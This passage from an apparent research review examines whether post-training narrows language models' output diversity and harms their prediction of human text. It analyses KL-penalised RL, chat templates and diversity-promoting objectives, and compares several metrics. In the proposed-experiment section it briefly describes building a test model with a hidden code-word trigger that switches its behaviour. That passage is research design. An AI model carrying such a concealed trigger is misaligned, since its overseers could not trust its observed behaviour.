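If all the responses are equally useful, the last factor makes no difference, and training only raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. Changing the temperature can reverse the resulting overconfidence, so nothing would be lost.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to judge the response more typical of a base model as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but not that this preference is the main cause of repetition. Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their diversity during SFT, before any preference tuning. The theory also can't explain why RLHF changed the order in which Llama 2 ranked possible words, unless the rewards for usefulness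 changed it.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in creative writing, asking a model for a distribution of replies produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovers 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. The paper's explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

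The benefit may not come from the probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for a list of answers. When the models could give up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the request raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8 to 87.2 percent. Moving the plain request to the system prompt, which sets general instructions for a conversation, had a larger effect, reducing GPT-4o's coverage to 76.3 percent.

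A list also differs from a set of independent samples, because the jokes the model has already written are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. A list shows that the model can produce responses it rarely gives when asked for only one, but not that it represents how often people would write each of them. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to name a US state gave Alaska a probability of 17 percent, which is probably well above the share of people who would name it.

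### Chat templates

The chat template itself may trigger the assistant's narrow style. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the template. They measured the embedding distance between responses on six tasks and the entropy of topics, destinations or book titles on three. Removing the template raised diversity in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the distance at least doubled for three of the five models. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.38.

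Yun and colleagues then tested altered versions of the template. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain text with the words "user" and "assistant" gave more variety than the full template but less than the bare instruction. Models seem to respond to the layout of a conversation, even without the exact markers from their training. With the template, next-token entropy was also lower early in the response, so the response settled on one direction sooner.

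This supports the view that much of the variety is only harder to reach, because the weights and the sampling settings were the same in both conditions. But Yun and colleagues didn't include base models, so we don't know what share of the lost variety came back. Without the template, a model may also fail to follow the instruction and drift off topic, which raises the distance without making the model a better predictor.

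Other evidence suggests that removing the assistant's format only partly helps. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people's choices better without chat templates but still worse than base models did. Removing Olmo 3's reasoning section restored much of the variety in summaries but hardly any on most other tasks.

### Does stating a distribution count as predicting?

Post-trained models can often report how a group's answers are distributed but can't reproduce that distribution when simulating its members. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the World Values Survey, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37 percent of questions, even when the prompt named the country.

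Strictly, such a model isn't a predictor, because its output probabilities don't match the distribution of people's answers. But a researcher can build a predictor from it by asking for the percentages and then drawing an answer at random with ordinary software. Meister and colleagues mention this possibility but note that existing simulations of people don't work this way. Liu and colleagues instead propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights that favour the model's own top answer. Across six models and three surveys, this raised agreement with that top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but the distance from people's answers grew from 0.288 to 0.338. The average describes the model's behaviour more faithfully but doesn't change it.

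Whether the distinction matters depends on the use. Someone forecasting a poll needs only the percentages. Simulating whole respondents is harder, because each person's answers have to fit together. A researcher could sample an answer to the first question from the model's stated percentages, add it to the prompt, ask for the percentages on the next question given that answer, and repeat. This follows the chain rule of probability, but the model would have to state good conditional percentages at every step, which is harder than stating good percentages for each question separately.

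The method fails for free text, because a 200-word letter would require the model to state a distribution over thousands of possible tokens at every step. The simulated patients that Binz and colleagues have in mind need to talk, and Hubinger and colleagues' plan to get expert work from a predictor depends on text that the model itself writes. Describing the distribution isn't enough for these uses.

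Accurate stated percentages are also weak evidence that the base model's ability to predict people's words survives. They show that the weights hold information about people, but a model could learn facts about public opinion and report them as it reports the population of France, without being able to continue a text as members of the public would.

### An experiment to decide the question

A decisive experiment would need a model that has clearly lost predictive ability and whose base version is public, such as Qwen3 14B. Researchers would train soft prompts of increasing length for both versions, using several kinds of human text, until the loss stopped falling. They would repeat each search from different starting values and fit a temperature for both versions. They would then measure the loss on kinds of text not used in the search. A soft prompt trained on news and forum posts can't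 contain much information about recipes or private letters, so an improvement on those would have to come from the weights.

Researchers could use two artificial models to test how far to trust the result. The first would be a base model trained to write like an assistant unless the prompt contains a code word. If the code word restored the model's original loss, the ability would still be there, and a soft prompt should be able to recover it. The second would be a base model pretrained without one kind of text, such as recipes. If a soft prompt lowered this model's loss on recipes by more than it lowers an ordinary base model's, the difference would show how much the method can add without any hidden knowledge.

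The researchers would also retrain both versions of Qwen3 on the first kinds of text and track their losses on the others. If a short soft prompt closed nearly all of the gap on unfamiliar text, the predictor would only have been harder to reach. If soft prompts left much of the gap but brief retraining closed it, the knowledge would still be in the weights, though no prompt the search could find would bring it out. If the gap on unfamiliar text remained even after long retraining, the model would have lost part of the predictor. Repeating the tests with an author's name or a date in the text would show whether the response to context had returned along with the lower loss.

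## Which tuning methods keep most of the predictor

Post-training may damage the predictor because acting as an assistant conflicts with prediction, or only because of the objectives and data that developers now use. Li and colleagues' argument about planning implies a conflict, which would mean that any method that produces a good assistant reduces predictive ability to some extent. If the objectives and data cause the damage, developers could avoid it by changing them. Binz and colleagues ask the same question about their results on people's choices.

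The usual stages of post-training are hard to sort into harmful and harmless ones. In Olmo 3, SFT removed most of the variety in one line of models, and DPO removed a good deal in another. On SimBench, though, adding DPO to an SFT model sometimes brought its answers closer to people's. So it is more useful to ask what distribution each objective and dataset pushes a model towards.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

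For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, that distribution has an exact formula. Write π for the model in training. As before, π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the responses come from π. Written out as a sum over responses, this is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

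J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to one. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π* itself. For any two responses a and b, Z cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities:

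π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the likelier answer earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.1. Tuning multiplies the odds by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which raises them from 1.5 to about 223 and gives the likelier answer a probability of 99.6 percent. If both answers earn the same reward, the odds are multiplied by 1 and the split stays at 60/40. If people also split 60/40, the change to 99.6 percent raises the loss from 0.673 to 2.17.

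A larger β would do less damage. With β at 1, the same rewards would give the more likely answer a probability of only 71 percent. But developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

The formula covers only the model's own responses to the training prompts, so neither the reward nor the penalty directly constrains how well the model predicts a Reddit thread or a news story. Any rise in loss on such text is a side effect of changing weights that the model uses for both tasks, and we can't calculate its size from the formula.

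### Conditioning or built-in collapse?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The starting model is the prior distribution, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that reweights it, and π* is the result. The penalty changes the training objective from maximising reward to matching a distribution. Korbak and colleagues think this explains how RLHF can preserve the original model's fluency and diversity.

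Their reading works best when the reward only rules out certain texts. Suppose a developer wants a model that never swears but otherwise writes as before. The target distribution gives zero probability to texts that contain swearing and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every text with a swear word would give the same distribution. This is conditioning in the strict sense, and it gives Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis a mathematical form.

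Graded rewards are less benign. In the 60/40 example, a reward difference of 0.5 counts as 148-to-1 evidence for the likelier answer, a strength set only by the reward's scale and the choice of β. The Bayesian reading is mathematically correct, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence is reasonable.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue that the optimum of the usual objective is itself collapsed. With β at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another that was equally probable before tuning. They also object that when rewards are equal, a rare correct response never becomes more probable relative to a common one, however weak the penalty.

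The exponential effect is clearly bad for a predictor, but the treatment of equal rewards is not. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have a high probability, so they count it as a failure when a good but rare response stays rare. But if people give two good answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, a predictor should keep those proportions.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the formula to argue that collapse can't happen, proving that the best policy gives some probability to every response the starting model could produce. This result is true, but it allows probabilities close to zero. In the example, the second answer still has 0.4 percent, and a predictor that gives 0.4 percent to what 40 percent of people say is badly wrong.

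Rewarding correct answers removes human errors from a model's output, even when it preserves variety among the correct answers. Suppose 60 percent of people solve a problem, 40 percent make a common mistake, and the starting model reproduces both figures. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1, the best policy gives the mistake a probability of 0.003 percent. This is desirable when a user asks for the solution, but a conditionable model would still predict the mistake when the context called for a typical student's answer. Nothing in the objective trains the model to make this distinction.

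### When training misses the optimum

Real training can also narrow a model more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty produced a model that wrote only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

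At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should be the same as in the starting model. If the starting model wrote 1 nearly every time, the runs that ended on 1 would fit the formula, but the runs that ended on 2 would not. Those runs may have ended on 2 by chance. Whichever number a model happens to write more often early in training receives more of the reward, and training can then make it even more frequent.

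*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way training can miss the optimum. When every correct response earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the optimum is the starting model with its wrong responses removed, but a network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. If the penalty is weak, training mainly pushes the model to avoid wrong responses, and the easiest way may be to concentrate on a few responses that are reliably correct. Lowering β would then reduce variety even though all correct responses earn the same reward. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. This effect can hardly explain the experiment with 1 and 2, because a network of that size can easily represent an even split between two numbers.

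One proposed remedy is to reverse the direction of the KL penalty, so that the model pays a high price for abandoning anything the starting model often wrote. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for this case:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here, Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the rewards and β of the 60/40 example, the formula gives 93/7 instead of 99.6/0.4, which is closer to 60/40 but still far from it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues for replacing the usual penalty, because training with verifiable rewards often raises a model's accuracy on one attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

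### Objectives that aim for variety

Slocum and colleagues trace the narrowing to two jobs that the KL penalty does at once. It rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and it penalises responses that the starting model finds unlikely. They give each job its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses, and H(π, π₀) is the average negative log-probability that the starting model gives them. When α equals β, the objective is the ordinary one. A larger α flattens the distribution over whole responses without changing their order. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each next token instead, which can soon produce gibberish.

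The method also shows how strongly preference tuning can exaggerate a majority. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer one of two responses to which the starting model assigns equal probability. With α and β both at 0.1, the best policy produces the preferred response 99.9999 percent of the time. With α at 1, it does so 80 percent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it.

A model that matches the raters' share may still predict people badly, because most raters may prefer a polished poem to a clumsy one even if most people would write the clumsy one. Raising α also flattens the starting model's own distribution. In the 60/40 example, setting α to 0.2 with β at 0.1 lowers the likelier answer's probability from 99.6 to 94 percent. But if the rewards are equal, the same settings turn 60/40 into 55/45, while the ordinary penalty would leave the split unchanged.

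Slocum and colleagues tested the method on diversity, mathematics and calibration:

- They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on a set of human preferences, then drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured embedding distance and had GPT-4o mini rate how much the responses disagreed and how varied their content was. For the same quality, their method gave more diversity than DPO at a raised temperature on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure.
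- On hard problems from GSM8K, with 128 attempts at each, the method beat standard DPO by 10 percent. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.
- On two sets of factual multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model less well calibrated than it had been before preference tuning, while higher values of α made it better calibrated.

The calibration result is encouraging, but the starting model had already undergone SFT, so the result doesn't show how a base model would have scored. The test also compared confidence with correct answers, not with the answers people give.

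Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's objective but change the response pairs it trains on. They sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They then pair the most unusual high-scoring response, as the chosen one, with the most typical low-scoring response, as the rejected one.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and it named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity by counting the different values for each attribute in 10,000 attempts and dividing by the number of valid replies. The new method raised this score by up to 30 percent over the instruct model and up to 46 percent over ordinary DPO. In a second task, writing keywords for stories, diversity rose by 75 percent with little change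 in quality. More distinct names don't necessarily make a more realistic population, because many real people share a name and a predictor would have to repeat the common ones at the right rate.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both diversity and quality. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were trained this way on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. Compared with models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, they scored higher on two tests of response quality, and their responses varied more in both meaning and four-word sequences.

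GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good responses end up equally likely. Among the responses above a quality threshold, it picks the one that the starting model finds most likely, z, and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

In the 60/40 example with equal rewards, this adds 0.04 to the reward of the rarer answer, just enough to produce a 50/50 split. That helps someone who wants many different ideas, but it makes the model a slightly worse predictor if people really split 60/40.

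On open-ended requests, Qwen3 1.7B trained with MARA produced an average of 4.1 or 4.6 functionally distinct responses, depending on the direction of the penalty. The starting model averaged 4.0, and models trained with two ordinary reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.9 to 4.0. But variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 in the starting model to about 0.19 with both MARA and the ordinary methods.

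Two newer proposals also change the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward itself, and treats a KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Its remedy divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. The probabilities should then settle in proportion to the original rewards, so two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would get about 67 and 33 percent. These probabilities would correctly predict people's answers only if the rewards were proportional to how often people gave each answer.

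*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) samples a group of responses to each prompt and builds a target distribution over them that gives better responses more probability but none zero. Training then moves the model towards this target as well as towards higher reward, the usual objective. The target depends on rewards, so it can preserve several ways of solving a problem without matching how often people use each one.

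### Spectrum Tuning

None of these objectives contains any data on how often people give each answer. Sorensen and colleagues supply such data in Spectrum Tuning, which starts from a base model and trains it on sources with many possible answers. The training tasks come from the Spectrum Suite, and the test tasks come from different sources. Each of the roughly 38,800 training sequences goes through these steps:

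1. Take a description of one source, such as a particular person's survey answers, and a set of outputs from it. Some outputs come with an input, such as the survey question.
2. Put the examples in random order after the description.
3. Compute the usual next-token loss, but only on the outputs and the marker that ends each one.
4. In a fifth of the sequences, leave out the description and ignore the loss on the first output, because nothing yet indicates what the source is.
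5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and go through the data only once.

This training teaches the model a distribution because the true probabilities give the lowest loss, and a single pass through the data leaves little chance to memorise each answer instead. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it has to assign probability to everything the source might produce. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier examples. Computing the loss only on outputs means that none of the training goes toward predicting the wording of the questions.

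Ordinary SFT also usually computes the loss only on responses, but its data typically contain one ideal response to each prompt, so it teaches a narrow distribution.

The table gives averages over Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lower is better in the first two rows, and the loss is relative to the Spectrum-tuned models.

| Test | Base | Instruct | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on multiple-choice answers, with examples | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
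| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, no examples | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, no examples | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |

The improvement over the base models is smaller than it appears in the last row. When the base models were given only a description, fewer than 20 percent of their answers were valid. With three examples instead of a description, the base models produced 37.2 distinct valid answers and the Spectrum-tuned models produced 42.1. The base models could evidently produce varied answers but couldn't follow the description.

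The lower loss on multiple-choice answers may also partly reflect format, since a model that has learned to give only the permitted answers puts less probability on other text. The divergence is better evidence of prediction because it counts only the permitted answers. It improved in 10 of 21 comparisons with the base models, worsened in 1 and didn't change significantly in the other 10. Spectrum Tuning kept the base models' ability to predict free text in these tests but didn't improve it, since the average loss was the same. The instruct models' average loss on free text was 30 percent higher than the base models'.

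### What makes Spectrum Tuning work

Sorensen and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Computing the loss on every token raised the divergence only slightly, from 0.069 to 0.075. Computing the loss only on the last output raised the divergence to 0.103 and reduced the number of distinct valid answers produced without examples to 17.1. The models needed training in predicting from a description alone as well as after examples.

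The choice of data had a clear effect. The same method gave a divergence of 0.086 with about 3,900 sequences from the Spectrum Suite and 0.111 with the same number from ordinary tasks that test knowledge and skill. The base models' divergence was 0.083 (lower is better), so a model can lose some distributional alignment from training on ordinary tasks, even without reward or preference tuning. But 0.111 is still far below the instruct models' 0.228, so the kind of data probably explains only part of their loss.

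Starting from an instruct model worked almost as well as starting from a base model. The divergence fell to the same 0.069, and the loss was 8 percent higher on multiple-choice answers and 5 percent higher on free text. The test sources were not in the training data, so fairly brief training can evidently recover most of what the instruct models had lost on these tasks.

The method looks less robust when the embeddings of its special tokens change. The base models had no trained embeddings for the two or three special tokens that mark the format, so Sorensen and colleagues copied them from the instruct models. When they used the embeddings of ordinary brackets instead, the relative loss on multiple-choice answers rose to 1.43, higher than the untuned base models' 1.19, although the divergence fell slightly to 0.063. Random embeddings also raised the loss on free text by 25 percent.

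Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are worse at chat than instruct models. To make them chat at all, Sorensen and colleagues had to describe a helpful assistant in the prompt and sometimes add example conversations. On standard tests of knowledge and skill, the tuned models did about as well as base models and generally worse than instruct models.

People also judged Gemma's responses to two sets of open-ended requests. On one set, the Spectrum-tuned version gave more distinct usable responses than either the base or the instruct version. On the other, it did no better than the base version and often failed to meet requirements such as answering in five words.

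### Centaur and the unresolved conflict

Binz and colleagues use Centaur to argue that post-training can improve predictions of people. Like Spectrum Tuning, Centaur's fine-tuning computes the loss only on the tokens of interest, here people's responses. Its average gain on new tasks is a Cohen's d of 0.28 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even the low end would roughly offset the instruct models' average decline of 0.11. Some of the gain may come from learning the transcript format, which the new tasks shared.

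These results and Suh and colleagues' fine-tuning on surveys show that training after the base stage need not damage prediction. The outcome seems to depend on whether the data contain many real answers to the same kind of question. The results don't refute Li and colleagues, however, because a model that predicts survey answers or keyboard presses doesn't have to plan long responses. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the best chat performance and good distributions may fundamentally conflict. In that case, developers would need separate models for the two jobs, or a way to combine the models when answering.

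A direct test would mix assistant training and Spectrum Tuning in different proportions, then measure chat ability and loss on human text. If some mixture kept nearly all of the model's chat ability and predictive ability, the present damage would be due to the objectives and data. If every gain in chat ability made prediction worse, even with plenty of both kinds of data, the case that the two abilities conflict would be much stronger. Repeating the test with models of several sizes would show whether extra capacity removes the conflict.

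So far, the evidence for most methods covers only one or two measures. The table compares each method with the alternative in the second column. Empty cells mark combinations that nobody seems to have tested. For methods designed to promote variety, researchers have mostly tested variety, and only against other post-trained models.

| Method | Compared with | Loss on free text | Survey answers | Choices in experiments | Use of examples | Output diversity |
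|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | Base model | Same | Closer | Better (Number Game) | Better on fixed answers | Higher |
| Fine-tuning on surveys | Base model | | Closer | | | |
| Centaur | Base model | | Closer (SimBench) | Better | | |
| Soft Preference Learning | DPO | | | | | Higher |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | DPO | | | | | Higher |
| DARLING | Ordinary reinforcement learning | | | | | Higher |
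| MARA | Ordinary reinforcement learning | | | | | Mixed |

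## Whether the measures agree

If the measures always agreed, testing a tuning method on one or two of them would be enough. Whether they agree depends partly on their definitions and partly on how real models score on them.

### What a low loss guarantees

A model with zero excess loss in every context, including the prompts used in the tests, gives the true probabilities in all of them. It therefore matches survey answers, predicts people's choices as well as possible, adjusts its predictions correctly when the author or date changes, and varies its output as much as people do.

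No real model has zero excess loss, but Pinsker's inequality shows what a small excess guarantees. If P is the distribution of people's answers and Q the model's, then

TVD(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

The KL divergence here is the model's excess loss on the answer, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An excess of 0.02 nats means that the total variation distance is at most 0.10. This in turn limits the errors on the other measures:

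- The chance that two samples differ is within 20 percentage points of the figure for people.
- If the limit of 0.10 holds in two contexts, the change in any answer's probability from one to the other is within 20 points of the real change.
- The model's favourite answer is right at most 20 points less often than the best possible guess.

The true errors are usually smaller. When people split 70/30 and a model splits 95/5, the inequality allows a distance of up to 0.40, but the actual distance is 0.25.

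A small distance doesn't guarantee a low loss. If 1 percent of people choose an option that the model gives zero probability, the distance can be as small as 0.01 while the loss is infinite. A close match on surveys also doesn't limit the loss on novels or recipes. High variety doesn't guarantee a low loss either, since a model that writes random words can be extremely varied.

The guarantee also weakens quickly for longer texts, because the excess losses of the tokens add up. At 0.02 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens has an excess of 2 nats, and the inequality allows a distance of 1, which means no overlap. A model could therefore have a low loss per token and still write stories that are far less varied than people's.

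Researchers can rarely apply the inequality to ordinary text because they don't know the text's entropy. The inequality requires an upper bound on the post-trained model's excess loss, but the difference in loss between that model and its base model gives only a lower bound.

### How averages hide errors

Average loss can also be low when a model makes large errors on a few tokens. Suppose people split evenly on a survey question and a model answers 96.5/3.5. Its excess loss on that answer is 1 nat, and its distance from people's answers is 0.465. But if only one in 10,000 test tokens is such an answer, the error raises the average loss by just 0.0001 nats. The gap in average loss between TinyLlama's chat and base versions was 245 times as large, and it counted as only slight damage.

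Conversely, average loss can rise without any decline in the ability a researcher cares about. An assistant that has become worse at predicting the layout of forum pages will have a higher loss on forum text, even if it predicts the opinions in that text as well as before.

Researchers can avoid both problems by computing the loss only on the tokens that matter, as Binz and colleagues did with participants' choices. The result then applies only to that kind of token.

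### Two groups with different opinions

A survey can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose a population has two equally large groups. The first splits 90/10 on a question and the second 50/50, so the whole population splits 70/30. The table compares a perfect predictor with four flawed models. The distances are total variation distances, and the last three columns are averaged over the two groups.

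| Model | First group | Second group | Distance from population | Distance from groups | Loss | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 90/10 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0.509 | 34% |
| Ignores the group | 70/30 | 70/30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.611 | 42% |
| Swaps the groups | 50/50 | 90/10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.949 | 34% |
| Always even | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 50% |
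| Overconfident | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.389 | 2% |

The model that ignores the group matches the population exactly, although it doesn't respond to the context. The model that swaps the groups also matches the population, and its output is exactly as varied as people's, but it is wrong about both groups. The model with the most varied output always splits its answers 50/50, and it is wrong about the first group.

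Accuracy doesn't help much either. Guessing the more common answer is right 90 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second, so the overconfident model and the one that ignores the group are both right as often as the perfect predictor.

Only the loss and the distance from the groups single out the perfect predictor, and they rank the others differently. The model that ignores the group and the one that is always even have the same average distance from the groups, but the first has a lower loss. Its excess loss from ignoring the group is 0.102, the mutual information between group and answer.

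### Three model families

Sorensen and colleagues measured loss, distributional alignment and output variety on the same three pairs of models. Each arrow in the table goes from the base model to the instruct model. The last row covers only the instruct models and gives the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts when the prompt contained a description but no examples.

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
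|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on World Values Survey answers | 1.50 → 4.10 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Distinct valid answers | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 24 |

Llama does best on all three measures. Its instruct model stays closest to its base model on the first two, and on the third it produces about four times as many distinct valid answers as the other instruct models. The pattern also holds beyond these two surveys. Llama's loss rose least, or fell, on all 15 held-out tasks for which Sorensen and colleagues list results, and its divergence did the same on all seven datasets.

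The base models aren't a sensible target for the last row, since few of their answers were valid without examples. Llama's higher count therefore shows that its instruct model is more varied than the other two, but not that it is closer to its base model.

The measures agree less well on finer comparisons. Instruction tuning raised Gemma's loss more than Qwen's on 12 of the 15 tasks, but it raised Qwen's average divergence slightly more than Gemma's (0.197 versus 0.179).

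Three families are too few for a meaningful correlation. If the measures were unrelated, the same family would still come first on all three measures one time in nine. The agreement may also come from a single cause, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will have a high loss, a high divergence and little variety.

Llama's advantage doesn't appear in every other test. Shapira and colleagues compared how well base and post-trained models predicted decisions in repeated games. Llama's base models won all 17 of their comparisons, while Qwen's post-trained models won 15 of 97 and Gemma's won 2 of 30. These counts don't measure how large the wins were, and they cover several generations of each family. Still, these results alone wouldn't identify Llama as the family that post-training damaged least.

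### Six pairs of models on Reddit

No published study seems to have correlated all five measures across many models. Kang and colleagues came closest, applying several measures to the same six pairs. Besides perplexity, they computed the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different replies among up to eight replies to each Reddit thread.

They also used MAUVE, a score that compares a collection of human texts with a collection of model texts. It turns each text into an embedding and sorts the embeddings into clusters. Write P for the share of human texts in each cluster and Q for the share of model texts. MAUVE mixes the two in every proportion λ from 0 to 1,

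R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and plots exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) against exp(−c · KL(P‖R)), where c is a fixed constant. The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 when the two collections are indistinguishable, and it falls if the model either leaves out things that people write or writes things that people rarely do.

The table shows how post-training changed each score.

| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Effective number of different replies | MAUVE |
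|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | × 1.25 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 0.966 → 0.900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | × 1.75 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 0.965 → 0.695 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | × 2.50 | 6.4 → 4.1 | 0.967 → 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | × 2.51 | 6.5 → 4.4 | 0.956 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 14B | × 6.48 | 6.3 → 3.3 | 0.955 → 0.777 |
| Qwen3 8B | × 8.97 | 6.5 → 3.5 | 0.957 → 0.752 |

Post-training made every model worse by all three measures, but the measures differ on which models it damaged most. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation between the rise in perplexity and the fall in the number of different replies is about 0.9, but between the rise in perplexity and the fall in MAUVE it is only 0.26. For example, perplexity rose much less for Llama than for Qwen3 14B, but MAUVE fell more.

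Six pairs are still very few, and four of them are Qwen models, so neither correlation is reliable. The variety scores are also slightly too high, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before computing them. Repeating a reply word for word therefore didn't lower a model's score.

The way MAUVE works could explain why it disagrees with the other measures. It compares replies without the threads they answer, so shuffling a model's replies among the threads would leave its score unchanged. It also uses only one reply per thread at a time, so a model that always gave the same reply to a thread could score well if its replies varied enough from one thread to the next. Qwen3 14B may be such a model, narrow within each thread but fairly varied across threads. This doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 7B has a far lower MAUVE score than Qwen2.5 14B even though their perplexities rose by almost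 the same factor.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric is definitive, and argue for base models from the agreement of several tests they treat as independent. The tests are not fully independent, because all of them prompt base and post-trained models differently. A poor instruction could therefore have lowered every post-trained score.

### What a reply does in a conversation

Kang and colleagues also compared the dialogue acts in people's and models' replies in MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. A dialogue act is what a turn does, such as giving information, making a request or saying thank you. The researchers used a classifier to label the models' replies, then measured how far the mix of acts was from people's, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The classifier gave exactly the right labels for 88.6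 percent of people's own replies, so part of the measured distance may come from its mistakes.

On this test, Qwen2.5 14B's distance from people fell from 0.175 to 0.119 after post-training, although its perplexity on the same conversations roughly quadrupled. Mistral Small's distance rose from 0.181 to 0.195, while its perplexity hardly changed. A model can evidently learn when a customer would ask a question and still be bad at predicting the words, or the reverse. Qwen2.5's improvement disappeared for sequences of two acts, where its base and instruct versions had almost the same distance (0.272 and 0.273).

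The measures conflict more clearly on what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. The tandem had the lowest distance of all on single dialogue acts (0.088). But on Reddit, a tandem with Mistral Small's base model as the writer had less variety than that base model alone (5.4 different replies, against 6.2) and a lower MAUVE score (0.934, against 0.966). Whether the tandem is a better simulator than its base model therefore depends on the measure. Kang and colleagues don't report its perplexity, which might have settled the question.

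### Opposite verdicts on post-training

Elsewhere, measures disagree even about whether post-training helps or hurts. Hu and colleagues found that it helped on survey questions where people mostly agreed and hurt where they didn't. Shapira and colleagues found that it hurt predictions in repeated games but helped in one-shot games. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning.

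The results for the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B conflict. The base version predicted people's choices better than any other model Binz and colleagues tested, with an average loss of 1.557. On SimBench, the post-trained version scored about twice as high as the base version. The tasks differ, and so does the method of reading the answers. Scoring both versions on both sets of tasks, with token probabilities and with stated percentages, would show how much of the conflict comes from the method.

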